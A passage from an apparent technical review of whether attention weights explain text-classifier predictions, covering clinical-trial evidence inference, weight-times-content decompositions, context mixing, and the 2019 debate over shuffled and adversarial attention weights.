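The strongest evidence that finding the right passage matters comes from an oracle test, which gives the classifier only the marked passages. The neural classifier scored 0.739 on this test, while the best classifier given full articles scored 0.520. Logistic regression on word counts scored 0.731, so even a simple model could get most of the answers right once it had the passage.

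The classifier without attention scored 0.472 when it received only the prompt. Some treatments tend to have significant effects and others don't, so the prompt alone contains some information about the result. Adding the article lowered the score to 0.440, probably because the network could not extract anything useful from so much text. With only the article, it scored 0.324. The best attention classifier scored only 0.048 higher than the prompt-only classifier.

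Lehman and colleagues concluded that their classifiers did not attend enough to the relevant evidence. They cited the gap of over 20 points and the attention mass on the evidence, which stayed below 14% even after pretraining in the versions they compared. The low scores show that the classifiers made poor use of the articles, but the gap doesn't establish that more attention on the evidence would have fixed this, because the oracle changes more than the attention weights.

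With a mass of $m$, the vector that attention passes on is a mixture of two averages:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = m\,\bar h_E + (1-m)\,\bar h_R$$

Here $\bar h_E$ is the weighted average of the hidden states inside the evidence, and $\bar h_R$ is that of the rest. Moving all attention to the evidence would set $m$ to 1 and remove the last term. The oracle does this too, but it also changes $\bar h_E$. In a full article, the recurrent unit may have processed 2,000 tokens before it reaches the marked passage, and the 32 numbers in its hidden state can still contain traces of other treatments and outcomes. In the oracle, the unit starts at the marked passage. Training is also easier because the passages are short and nearly every word in them matters.

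A further experiment, which Lehman and colleagues did not run, could separate these effects. It would run the recurrent unit over the whole article, force all the attention onto the marked tokens and train the rest of the classifier as usual. An F1 near 0.74 would mean that misplaced attention accounts for the gap, while a score closer to 0.52 would mean that the cause is distracting text the encoder had already mixed into the hidden states.

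The study's other results are some evidence that misplaced attention is not the whole explanation. Pretraining plain attention tripled the ratio of evidence to everything else in the mixture, $m/(1-m)$, from 0.05 to 0.15. If dilution were the main problem, F1 should have risen noticeably, but it did not. However, no variant had a mass above 17%, so we cannot tell from this study how a mass of 90% would affect F1.

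Removing text automatically is also much less reliable than removing it with a doctor's help. In *SemEval-2023 Task 7* (2023), a competition on another collection of clinical-trial data, systems had to decide whether a statement followed from a trial report. Systems that first selected evidence and judged the statement from it did not have a significantly higher F1 than those that used the whole report. The organizers' explanation was that leaving out relevant information hurts performance, and a system that reads the whole report avoids this.

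### The same separation in reading comprehension

The trial classifiers may have been too weak to benefit from better attention. *Rationalizing Text Matching* (Swanson, Yu and Lei, 2020) offers a comparison with a stronger encoder on MultiRC, a task in which a model receives a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and must decide whether the answer is true. People had marked which sentences in the passage answer the question.

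All of the paper's own models in the main comparison used the same pretrained encoder, RoBERTa, but they differed in how they matched the passage's sentences with the question and answer. Some used attention, and others used optimal transport, a method that pairs up the items of two sets to minimize a total penalty, with added constraints that allow only a few pairs. The scores are out of 100, and overlap is the F1 between the selected tokens and the marked ones.

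| Matching method | Task F1 | Overlap with marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 62.6 | 21.3 |
| Attention with sharper weights | 62.7 | 17.3 |
| Optimal transport, three pairs | 62.0 | 37.3 |
| Optimal transport, two pairs, trained on marked evidence | 61.0 | 51.3 |

Overlap varies by a factor of three, while task F1 stays within two points. The version with the lowest overlap has the highest task F1. About 17% of the tokens in MultiRC are evidence, so selecting every token would give an overlap of roughly 30, higher than that of either attention model. In an additional experiment with a recurrent encoder, the models not trained on marked evidence ranged from 15.7 to 29.1 in overlap but only from 59.5 to 61.4 in task F1.

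This comparison has the same weakness as the trial reports, because its models scored not far above the 50 or so expected from random guessing between true and false. If a model gets only a small part of its accuracy from the text, where its attention falls in the text cannot make much difference to its score.

### Later results on the trial reports

The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020), DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues enlarged the collection to 12,616 prompts about 3,346 articles and reached an F1 of 0.780. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), Li reached 0.925 with a 4-billion-parameter language model that runs on a laptop, and 0.940 with a version trained on all the training articles.

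| Classifier | With the article | Marked evidence only | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention classifier, 2019 (Lehman and colleagues) | 0.520 | 0.739 | 0.472 |
| Pipeline, 2020 (DeYoung and colleagues) | 0.780 | 0.851 | 0.511 |
| Fine-tuned language model, 2026 (Li) | 0.925 | not tested | 0.438 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the 2019 test set was smaller and Li's input was the title, the abstract and passages matching words in the prompt, up to 6,144 tokens. On the enlarged collection, the 2019 design with conditional attention scored 0.514 when given the article and 0.759 when given the marked evidence, so the new prompts alone did not make the task easier.

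The 2020 system was again a pipeline, the design that had done worst a year earlier. One model picks the sentence most likely to contain the evidence, and another labels the result from that sentence and the prompt. Both are versions of RoBERTa trained further on scientific text. The gap to the oracle shrank from over 20 points to 7. The improvement came from better models for these two steps, and the system had no attention layer over the whole article.

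DeYoung and colleagues also tested the pipeline without the prompt. When neither model received it, F1 fell from 0.780 to 0.510. But when the second model received a marked sentence, it scored 0.797 even without the prompt, so the prompt is needed mostly to find the right sentence.

Their validation scores show that AUC can stay high even when the sentence finder usually fails to put a correct sentence first. With the prompt, it had an AUC of 0.972 and put a correct sentence first 67% of the time. Without the prompt, the AUC was still 0.925, but a correct sentence came first only 25% of the time. This weakness of AUC in long articles probably also explains why the 2019 classifiers could have a high AUC but a low F1.

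The pipeline often answered correctly even when the sentence finder chose a sentence that was not marked as evidence. On the test data, the finder chose marked evidence for about two thirds of the prompts, but the pipeline answered 79% of all prompts correctly. If the second model was right about 85% of the time when given marked evidence, as in the oracle test, it must have been right on about two thirds of the remaining prompts. That is more than the roughly 51% achievable from the prompt alone. Many of the unmarked sentences the finder chose probably reported the same result in other words.

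In later systems, evidence selection and labeling sometimes improve together and sometimes don't. *Document Structure in Long Document Transformers* (2024) trained two models for long texts to label the trials and select the evidence, with various markers for headings and paragraphs in the input. For the stronger model, LongT5, F1 for evidence selection ranged from 68.9 to 77.2, while F1 for the label stayed between 79.9 and 81.5 and was highest with no markers. For the weaker model, LED, the two scores mostly rose together. Both models selected evidence as a separate output, so the evidence scores measure how well they found evidence, not their attention weights.

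Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, asked language models to answer the prompts and support each answer with paragraphs from the article. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 had an F1 of 86 for its answers and 64 for its evidence when it cited paragraphs as it answered. When a separate search tool chose the evidence after GPT-4 had answered, the scores were 87 and 24. The 24 measures the search tool's choices, which could not have affected the answers. When the tool instead chose two paragraphs beforehand and GPT-4 received only those, GPT-4's answer score fell to 74.

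Buchmann and colleagues found a link between evidence and correctness within each model. When they ranked answers by whether another model judged the evidence to support them, the top answers were right more often than in a random order. This also held for evidence that the search tool found after the model had answered. Good evidence can therefore indicate a correct answer even when the model didn't use that evidence to produce it, because the tool searched with the model's answer, and an article is more likely to contain support for a true answer than for a false one.

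In a retriever trained on the same collection, accuracy fell when attention agreed more closely with the doctors. *Beyond Topical Similarity* compared a version without supervised attention to one with a strong penalty for attending outside the evidence the doctors had marked. With the penalty, overlap with that evidence rose from 0.151 to 0.170, but the fraction of relevant passages that the retriever ranked first fell from 0.202 to 0.175.

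Li's model gives no evidence with its answers, so its output doesn't show which sentences it used. Li instead removed parts of the input. Without the article, F1 fell from 0.925 to 0.438, so most of the accuracy depends on the text. With only the title, F1 was 0.533, either because some titles state the result or because the model had seen the trial before. The test labels have been public since 2019 and may also have been in the base model's training data.

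The model's score is well above the 0.851 that the 2020 classifier achieved with the marked evidence, so this oracle score was a limit for that classifier and not for the task. The gap between a classifier's score and its oracle score depends on both how well it finds the evidence and how well it interprets the evidence it gets.

Li also swapped the treatment and the comparator in each prompt, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. If a drug raised an outcome compared with placebo, placebo lowered it compared with the drug, so an answer of "increased" should become "decreased". Only 67% of the model's "increased" and "decreased" answers changed direction. In the other third, the model generally kept an answer that the article contradicts once the comparison is reversed.

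## Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

In the trial classifiers, attention could move toward the evidence without much change in accuracy. This may be partly because a hidden state's effect on the label depends on what it contains as well as on its attention weight, which sets how much of it enters the average.

### Weight times content

Suppose the output layer is linear, so that it computes a label's score as the dot product of the averaged vector with a learned vector $w$. The score then splits into one term per position:

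$$s = w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w \cdot h_t)$$

The factor $w \cdot h_t$ measures how much the content at position $t$ counts for or against that label. Sun and Lu (2020) call it the token's polarity score in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*. The table gives an example with an invented three-token review and the label "positive".

| Token | Weight | Content | Contribution |
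|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| superb | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| slow | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The total is 0.57. A heatmap would shade "film" darkest, although that word supplies only 12% of the score. It would also shade "slow" lightly, like a word that weakly supports the label, although "slow" counts against it. Softmax weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counts for or against a label. With three labels, as in the trial reports, each label has its own $w$, so "greater" could raise the score of "increased" and lower that of "decreased" with the same attention weight.

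These contributions compare the score with zero, which is what the output layer would compute from an average vector of zeros. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every split of a prediction into contributions depends on some such reference point. Deleting a token is a different comparison, because the softmax then shares out its weight among the others. If nothing else changes, deleting token $t$ lowers the score by

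$$\frac{\alpha_t\,(w \cdot h_t - s)}{1-\alpha_t}$$

Deleting "superb" lowers the score from 0.57 to −0.04. Deleting "film" raises it to 1.67, because most of the freed weight goes to "superb". By this measure, "film" has the largest effect of the three, but it lowers the score, so anyone who reads its dark shading as support would get the direction wrong.

The split is exact only for a linear output layer. Lehman and colleagues passed the average through another network, where one token's effect can depend on the other tokens.

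### What gradients and LIME add to the weight

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out what two kinds of attribution method, which score tokens by their importance to a prediction, compute for a classifier with a single transformer-style attention layer. The first kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a token's input vector $x_t$. With one head, it is

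$$\nabla_{x_t} f = \alpha_t\left[W_v^\top w + \frac{w \cdot (v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_k^\top q\right]$$

Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ turn the token's vector into its value $v_t$ and its key, $\bar v$ is the weighted average of all the values, $q$ is the classification token's query, and $d$ is the number of components in a key. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the token's value while its weight stays fixed. The second is the effect of changing its weight. This effect depends on whether the token's content is above or below the average, as in the deletion example. Both terms are multiplied by $\alpha_t$, so gradients and attention should correlate somewhat in a shallow model. But $w$ can make the result negative however large the weight.

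The second method, LIME, replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For a long document without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues show that a word's LIME score is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t - \alpha'_t\, w \cdot v'_t\right)$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the weight and value of the placeholder in the same position. The first term is again weight times content. If the content is zero, the word's attention weight drops out of this term, whatever its size.

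In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier gave its highest attention weight to "popular", but no other method ranked that word first. All the methods marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one version of the gradient method showed that it lowered the score.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that such methods give more useful insight than attention weights. Their formulas show that the weights leave out the output layer, but not that LIME's score is the correct one. That score changes with the placeholder, which the researchers say should be chosen carefully. The proofs also cover only one layer, without the skip connections and additional nonlinear steps of a full transformer.

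### Training can link weights to content

The weights would be a better guide if words with strong content also tended to get more attention. Sun and Lu analyzed when training produces this pattern. Their main classifier has two labels and feeds word vectors into attention without an encoder, so each word has the same attention score and polarity score everywhere in the collection. The attention score of a word is $e = h \cdot V/\lambda$, where $V$ is a learned query and $\lambda$ a scaling factor.

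They call a word positive if it appears much more often in positive documents, negative if it appears much more often in negative ones, and neutral if it appears about equally in both. Training tends to raise the polarity of positive words and lower that of negative ones. It has two main effects on attention scores:

- One raises the scores of both positive and negative words, and shrinks with $1/\lambda^2$.
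- The other pushes positive and negative words in opposite directions, depending on the sign of $V \cdot w$, and shrinks only with $1/\lambda$.

As $\lambda$ grows, the second effect dominates. With vectors of 100 components and $\lambda = 10$, the usual choice (the square root of the number of components), positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones. With $\lambda = 100$, positive words in a collection of film-review sentences had lower scores than neutral ones.

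Accuracy changed little with $\lambda$. On those sentences it was 82.2% at $\lambda = 10$, 81.2% at 100 and 79.6% at 10,000. On longer film reviews it was 89.2%, 89.3% and 89.3%. A large $\lambda$ makes the weights nearly equal, so the classifier takes a plain average and its prediction depends mainly on the polarity scores. A classifier can therefore be accurate even when its attention weights show almost nothing about how it reaches its predictions.

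Even at $\lambda = 10$, some neutral words had large weights. In the text "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, and "progress" got the largest weight only because its score was the least negative.

### A hidden state carries other words too

The decomposition so far assigns a contribution to each position. We can attribute that contribution to the word at that position only if the hidden state mainly describes that word, but encoders are designed to add information from the surrounding words.

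A simplified case shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose each hidden state is a weighted mixture of word vectors, and word $i$ makes up a fraction $m_{ti}$ of the state at position $t$. The share of word $i$ in the final average is then

$$\tilde\alpha_i = \sum_t \alpha_t\, m_{ti}$$

Suppose a model reads the text "utterly dull." and gives each word a weight of 0.1 and the full stop a weight of 0.8. Each word's state contains only that word, while the full stop's state is 30% "utterly", 60% "dull" and 10% full stop. The weighted average of the states is then 34% "utterly", 58% "dull" and 8% full stop, even though the full stop received 80% of the attention.

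Real encoders are not linear mixtures, but Brunner, Liu and colleagues used gradients to estimate the mixing in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). They measured how strongly each hidden state responded to small changes in every input token, then calculated the share of the total response that came from the token at the same position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, 30% of hidden states responded more strongly to another token than to the one at their own position.

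A state can still keep a clear trace of its own word when most of its response comes from other words. Brunner and colleagues applied a learned linear transformation to last-layer states and could then match 93% of them to the right token in the sentence.

They also found that nearby tokens contribute the most, even in the last layer, though the classification token was an exception. Mixing should therefore distort the total attention on a whole marked sentence less than it distorts the weight on a single word.

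### Different weights can give the same average

Even if each hidden state describes only its own word, different attention weights can produce the same result. Suppose three hidden states each consist of a single number: 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an average of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The output layer receives the same input in both cases, although one heatmap highlights the middle token and the other highlights the two outer ones.

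If a text has $n$ tokens and each hidden state has $d$ components, keeping the weighted average the same puts $d$ constraints on the attention weights, and keeping their sum at 1 adds one more. That leaves at least $n-d-1$ independent ways to change the weights without changing the average. For a trial report of 4,200 tokens and hidden states with 32 components, there are at least 4,167. Softmax weights are all positive, and they stay positive if the change is small enough. Brunner and colleagues proved the corresponding result for transformer heads. BERT's values have 64 components per head, so for any text of 66 or more tokens, infinitely many sets of weights give the same head output.

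The result shows only that some changes to the weights do not change the output. Most changes do, and the proof does not show that the model could have produced the alternative weights. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, which restrict the possible patterns. In the three-token example, a dot-product head that uses the hidden states themselves as keys would compute scores of 0, $q$ and $2q$. The middle score would always lie halfway between the other two, so this head could produce neither of the two patterns above. It could produce an average of 1 only with equal weights.

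Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, tested this restriction on a one-layer transformer trained on film reviews. Keys with 64 components limit the table of attention scores to rank 64, which means at most 64 of its rows are independent. For each sampled review of 66 to 128 tokens, the researchers built 1,000 alternative tables of weights. All of them needed a higher rank than the head could produce. But the researchers generated these tables at random, so there may be other alternatives that the head could produce.

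Different attention weights can lead to the same prediction, which may also be harmless when a text contains several clues that would each be enough. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) gives the example of a favorable film review in which several passages would each justify the label, so high attention on any one of them could produce that label. A heatmap that highlights one passage would still mislead readers who took it to mean that the prediction needed that passage.

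Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that cancels out in the head's output. Both patterns in the three-token example become 0, 0.2 and 0.4. These numbers no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative. Naim and Asher also require the weights to sum to 1, which turns both patterns into equal weights of one third. In BERT's middle layers, effective attention removed a large peak on the separator token, which marks the break between two passages of text.

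### Scaling weights by the length of the vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, reached a similar conclusion about the separator by a simpler route. They multiply each weight by the norm, or length, of the vector that it scales:

$$\lVert \alpha_t f(x_t) \rVert = \alpha_t \lVert f(x_t) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

The function $f$ turns a token's current state into a value and then applies the head's output matrix $W^O$. On 992 Wikipedia passages, BERT gave separators large weights, but the vectors $f$ produced for them were short. The rank correlation between weight and vector norm was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors, which a heatmap of the weights would not show because the weights had almost no relation to word frequency.

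A norm has no sign and does not depend on the label. Suppose that $w$ has length 1 and that the vectors for "film", "superb" and "slow" have lengths 4, 3 and 1. Multiplying each attention weight by its vector's norm gives 2.8, 0.6 and 0.1, so "film" still has by far the largest value. But its vector is almost at right angles to $w$, so it adds little to the score. The norm also measures the whole vector at a position, including the context that earlier layers have mixed into it.

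### Scaling by task information

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, change the classifier instead of reading its weights differently. They add a learned score $s_x$ for each word in the vocabulary, which is the same in every sentence:

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t\, s_{x_t} h_t, \qquad s_x = \sum_{k} u_x\, e_{x,k}$$

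Here $e_{x,k}$ is component $k$ of the word's input vector and $u_x$ is a learned number for that word. The aim is to give the averaged vector more information about each word apart from its context. In five classification tasks with five encoders, F1 mostly stayed about the same.

Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted the top-ranked token and counted how often the prediction changed. With additive attention, deleting the token with the largest weight changed 8.4% of predictions in the original models and only 7.3% in the models with word scores. When they ranked tokens by the weight times its gradient, the share of changed predictions rose from 11.7% to 14.0%. Dot-product attention showed the same pattern. In a second test, they deleted tokens in ranked order until the prediction changed, so a better ranking needs fewer deletions. The share of tokens they had to delete fell slightly with the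 plain ranking, from 44% to 39%, and fell from 32% to 17% with the gradient ranking.

The decomposition suggests why a large weight need not mean a large contribution. In the new model, a position contributes $\alpha_t s_{x_t}(w \cdot h_t)$ to a linear score. The gradient of the score with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $s_{x_t}(w \cdot h_t)$, so multiplying it by $\alpha_t$ gives the whole contribution. The weight alone omits the word score $s_{x_t}$ and the content term $w \cdot h_t$.

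The learned word scores are not much use as explanations by themselves, because their signs do not match the labels. In a task on drug side effects, "withdrawal" had a negative score although it points toward the positive class. The method also requires training a new model, so it cannot explain an existing model's predictions.

### Tracing attention through the layers

Attention rollout addresses context mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer $l$ to get a table of weights $W_l$, then compute

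$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, which adds each position's old state to its new one. Multiplying the tables adds up every path from an input token to a final state. This repeats the calculation from the "utterly dull." example for every layer, with attention weights as the mixing fractions. In a transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural, rollout matched the effect of blanking out each word much better than last-layer attention did. On a sentiment task, however, it barely improved the agreement with gradients.

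Rollout still treats attention weights as shares of information, so it ignores the content that each weight multiplies. It also assumes an equal split between the skip connection and attention, and it leaves out the other processing inside each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" to mean propagation within the rollout calculation, not exactly how the hidden states develop.

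The result is also the same for every label. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) produces a separate result for each label by combining gradients with relevance scores, which are computed by passing credit for the output backward through the network. But the method removes negative contributions, so its heatmap would not show "slow" as evidence against a positive label.

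### When the weights do track contribution

Weights rank contributions correctly if the hidden states mostly describe their own words and the contents have the same sign and similar size. But in the extreme case where every position has the same content $c$, the weights have no effect on the score, which is always $c$ because the weights sum to 1.

The useful case has two groups of tokens. Suppose that every evidence token has content close to $c$ and every other token has content close to zero. Then

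$$s \approx c \sum_{t \in E} \alpha_t = c \times \text{mass}$$

and the attention mass on the evidence directly determines the score. The classifier that Sun and Lu analyzed can come close to this when $\lambda$ is moderate and the strong words in a review all point the same way. It has no encoder to mix the words, and training tends to give the strong words both more attention and more content. In a mixed review, the same training gives high weights to praise and criticism alike, and their contributions partly cancel.

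A heatmap does not show whether these conditions hold. With a linear output layer, computing the contents takes one dot product per position. Detecting context mixing is harder because it requires tracing or changing the input words themselves.

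## Changing the weights of trained models

If attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction. Researchers can test this by overwriting the attention weights of a trained classifier while leaving its hidden states and output layer unchanged. Two 2019 papers reported that many predictions barely changed in versions of this test, and warned against treating the weights as reasons for a prediction. A third paper, from later that year, argued that some of these edits could not support the warning.

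### Correlation with other importance scores

Before changing any weights, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other ways of scoring words. A word's gradient score is how much the output changes when that word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. Its leave-one-out score is how much the output changes when the researchers delete the word and rerun the classifier. Most of their classifiers used a BiLSTM encoder, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so every hidden state can contain information from the whole document.

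They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the fraction of word pairs in a document that the two scores put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average $\tau$ per document for some of their collections, with a range where the classes differ. The averaging encoder computes each hidden state from one word alone.

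| Collection | Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| SST | Positive or negative sentence from a review | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
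| Diabetes | Whether a hospital patient has diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | Acute or chronic anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN | Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

On IMDB, a $\tau$ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. With the averaging encoder, the figure is about 83%. On 20 Newsgroups, the figure for the BiLSTM is 54% to 57%, close to that for unrelated rankings.

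The gap between the encoders is partly a consequence of how the scores work. With a linear output layer, the gradient of a label's score with respect to word $t$, for fixed weights, is

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \frac{\partial (w \cdot h_k)}{\partial x_t}$$

With the averaging encoder, a word affects only its own hidden state, so only the term for $k = t$ remains. The word's own attention weight multiplies that term, as in the one-layer model that Lopardo and colleagues analyzed. In a BiLSTM, a word with almost no attention weight can still have a large gradient because it affects other hidden states that have more weight. Jain and Wallace likewise suspected that the problem came from calculating attention from hidden states that many words influence and then displaying it over single words.

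Jain and Wallace anticipated two objections. The first is that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth either. They agreed, but pointed out that these two scores correlate better with each other than attention does with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The only exception was SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. The second is that most words in a long document hardly matter, so their ranking is noise that lowers $\tau$. They replied that the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. This is a good reply, but as they acknowledged, it leaves open whether attention agrees with the other scores about the few most important words.

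### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace examined a classifier's output for a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive, with heavy attention on "waste". They then searched for very different weights that would give the same output, and found a set that emphasized "was" instead. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. They also shuffled the original weights among the words 100 times, and the output changed by a median of only 0.006.

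The output layer converts a score into a probability with a curve that flattens near 0 and 1, so a small change in a probability this close to zero can reflect a larger change in the score. A rise from 0.010 to 0.016 requires the score to increase by about 0.48, which would move a prediction of 0.50 to 0.62. The review's score may therefore have depended on the weights more than the 0.006 change in probability suggests. Still, the classifier called the review negative with both sets of attention weights, and most readers want an explanation of that label.

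Jain and Wallace repeated both tests across their collections. Shuffling nearly equal weights would change little in any classifier, so they compared the largest weight in each document with how much shuffling changed the prediction. In many documents, one word had a large weight, but shuffling barely changed the prediction.

An optimizer searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from a text classifier's original weights but changed its output by no more than 0.01. The search used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure the difference. The JSD is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for two sets that give weight to entirely different tokens. If a given fraction of the weight moves from some tokens to others, the JSD is at most 0.69 times that fraction. For many documents, the optimizer found weights with a JSD close to 0.69 from the originals.

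Diabetes was an exception. When the classifier predicted that a patient was diabetic, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and the optimizer could not move the weights far without changing it too. Jain and Wallace thought that a few words are very strong signs of diabetes, and that the prediction drops when the attention weights on them are low. Records of patients without diabetes have no such words, and very different weights gave the same prediction. So the weights of a BiLSTM can matter a lot when the evidence is concentrated in a few places, which is also when a heatmap would be most useful.

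### Setting weights to zero

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the hidden states, rather than the words, by their importance to the output. They set one or more weights to zero, divided the remaining weights by their sum so that they added up to 1 again, and ran the output layer on the new average. Without the division, the average vector would have shrunk toward zero in a way the output layer had never encountered in training.

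The researchers trained classifiers on Yahoo Answers questions, which have ten possible topics, and on three collections of reviews with five or ten possible ratings. Some classifiers had one attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combined the words of each sentence and another that combined the sentences. In the hierarchical classifiers, the researchers edited only the attention weights on sentences.

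In their simplest test, Serrano and Smith removed the sentence with the largest attention weight and, separately, a random other sentence. The table shows how often each removal changed the label predicted by the hierarchical classifiers with recurrent encoders.

| Collection | Only the top sentence changed it | Only the random sentence changed it | Both did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
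| IMDB | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

The weights carry some information. On IMDB, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the label in 14.4% of reviews, compared with 3.6% for a random sentence. Serrano and Smith also measured how much the probabilities of all the labels changed. Removing the highest-weighted sentence nearly always had the larger effect, and in most of the exceptions the two sentences had almost equal weights.

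In every collection, removing the most attended sentence left the label unchanged in more than 80% of documents, even though the documents averaged only 4 to 16 sentences, depending on the collection. Serrano and Smith partly attributed this to redundancy, since any one of several sentences that mention sports may be enough to identify a question about sports. Even when the top weight exceeded the weight it was compared with by 0.4, removing either one often had nearly the same effect on the probabilities.

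In a harder test, they removed hidden states one after another, from the top of a ranking downward, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four rankings:

- a random order
- the attention weights
- the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each weight
- the gradient multiplied by the weight

Ranking by attention often did better than random order, but it did much worse than the two rankings that used gradients. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, ranking by the gradient alone needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

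The gradient with respect to an attention weight mostly reflects the content of the hidden state, which the weight leaves out. Removing states in order of attention therefore also removes some that count against the label, which makes the prediction harder to change. For a single removal, however, the size of the weight matters a great deal, and the gradient ranking does not take it into account. Across all 24 models, including those without encoders, the top item by attention changed the label more often than the top item by gradient in 14. A heatmap may therefore be a fair guide to the single most influential position but a poor one to the set of positions that together support a prediction.

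Serrano and Smith's comparison shows only that removing fewer hidden states than the attention ranking requires can often change a label. They do not claim that the gradient ranking is the right one. Finding the smallest set of removals that changes a label would have required trying every subset of a document's hidden states, which is not feasible.

They were also surprised by how many removals it took to change the label under any ranking. In classifiers with a recurrent encoder and one attention layer over hundreds of words, the label often stayed the same until most of the hidden states were removed. Labels changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which combines each word only with its close neighbors, and sooner still without any encoder. The likely reason is that a recurrent encoder copies the information that decides the label into many hidden states. But random removals also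 changed the label sooner in classifiers without an encoder, so these classifiers were more fragile in general.

### Does the classifier need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but rejected the conclusions drawn from the shuffled and adversarial weights. Before making their own edits, they tested whether attention affected the classifiers' performance. They trained new versions in which every hidden state always had the same weight and compared their F1 with that of normal classifiers.

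| Collection | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned attention improved scores by less than 0.01 on the last two collections, AG News and 20 Newsgroups. Wiegreffe and Pinter left both out of their later experiments because, if a classifier doesn't need attention, being able to change the attention weights freely is little evidence about attention elsewhere. Jain and Wallace also found their weakest correlations on 20 Newsgroups. But attention was just as unnecessary on AG News, where its correlation with gradients was about as high as on IMDB, so a classifier's not needing attention does not explain all the low correlations.

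A classifier that would perform just as well with equal weights still produces uneven ones, and software shades them in a heatmap in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter's result gives users a reason to run the equal-weights baseline first, and to ignore the heatmap if equal weights do as well. The Diabetes dataset had the largest performance gap between learned and equal weights, which fits with Jain and Wallace's finding that its weights were the hardest to replace.

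### Alternative weights from a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected mainly that attention weights cannot be separated from the model that computes them. The attention layer had been trained together with the encoder and the output layer, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the rest of the model and chose new ones separately for each document. There might be no single attention layer that could produce all of those weights, in which case they would not describe any possible classifier. Jain and Wallace had conceded part of this, writing that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer's parameters.

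The other objection was that attention provides *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. A binary classifier reduces the 179 weights of an average IMDb review to one number, so we should expect many sets of weights to lead to the same output. Jain and Wallace had already accepted that a prediction can have several good explanations, but they thought that the model should then highlight all of them. They also acknowledged that some people would be satisfied with an explanation that is merely sufficient.

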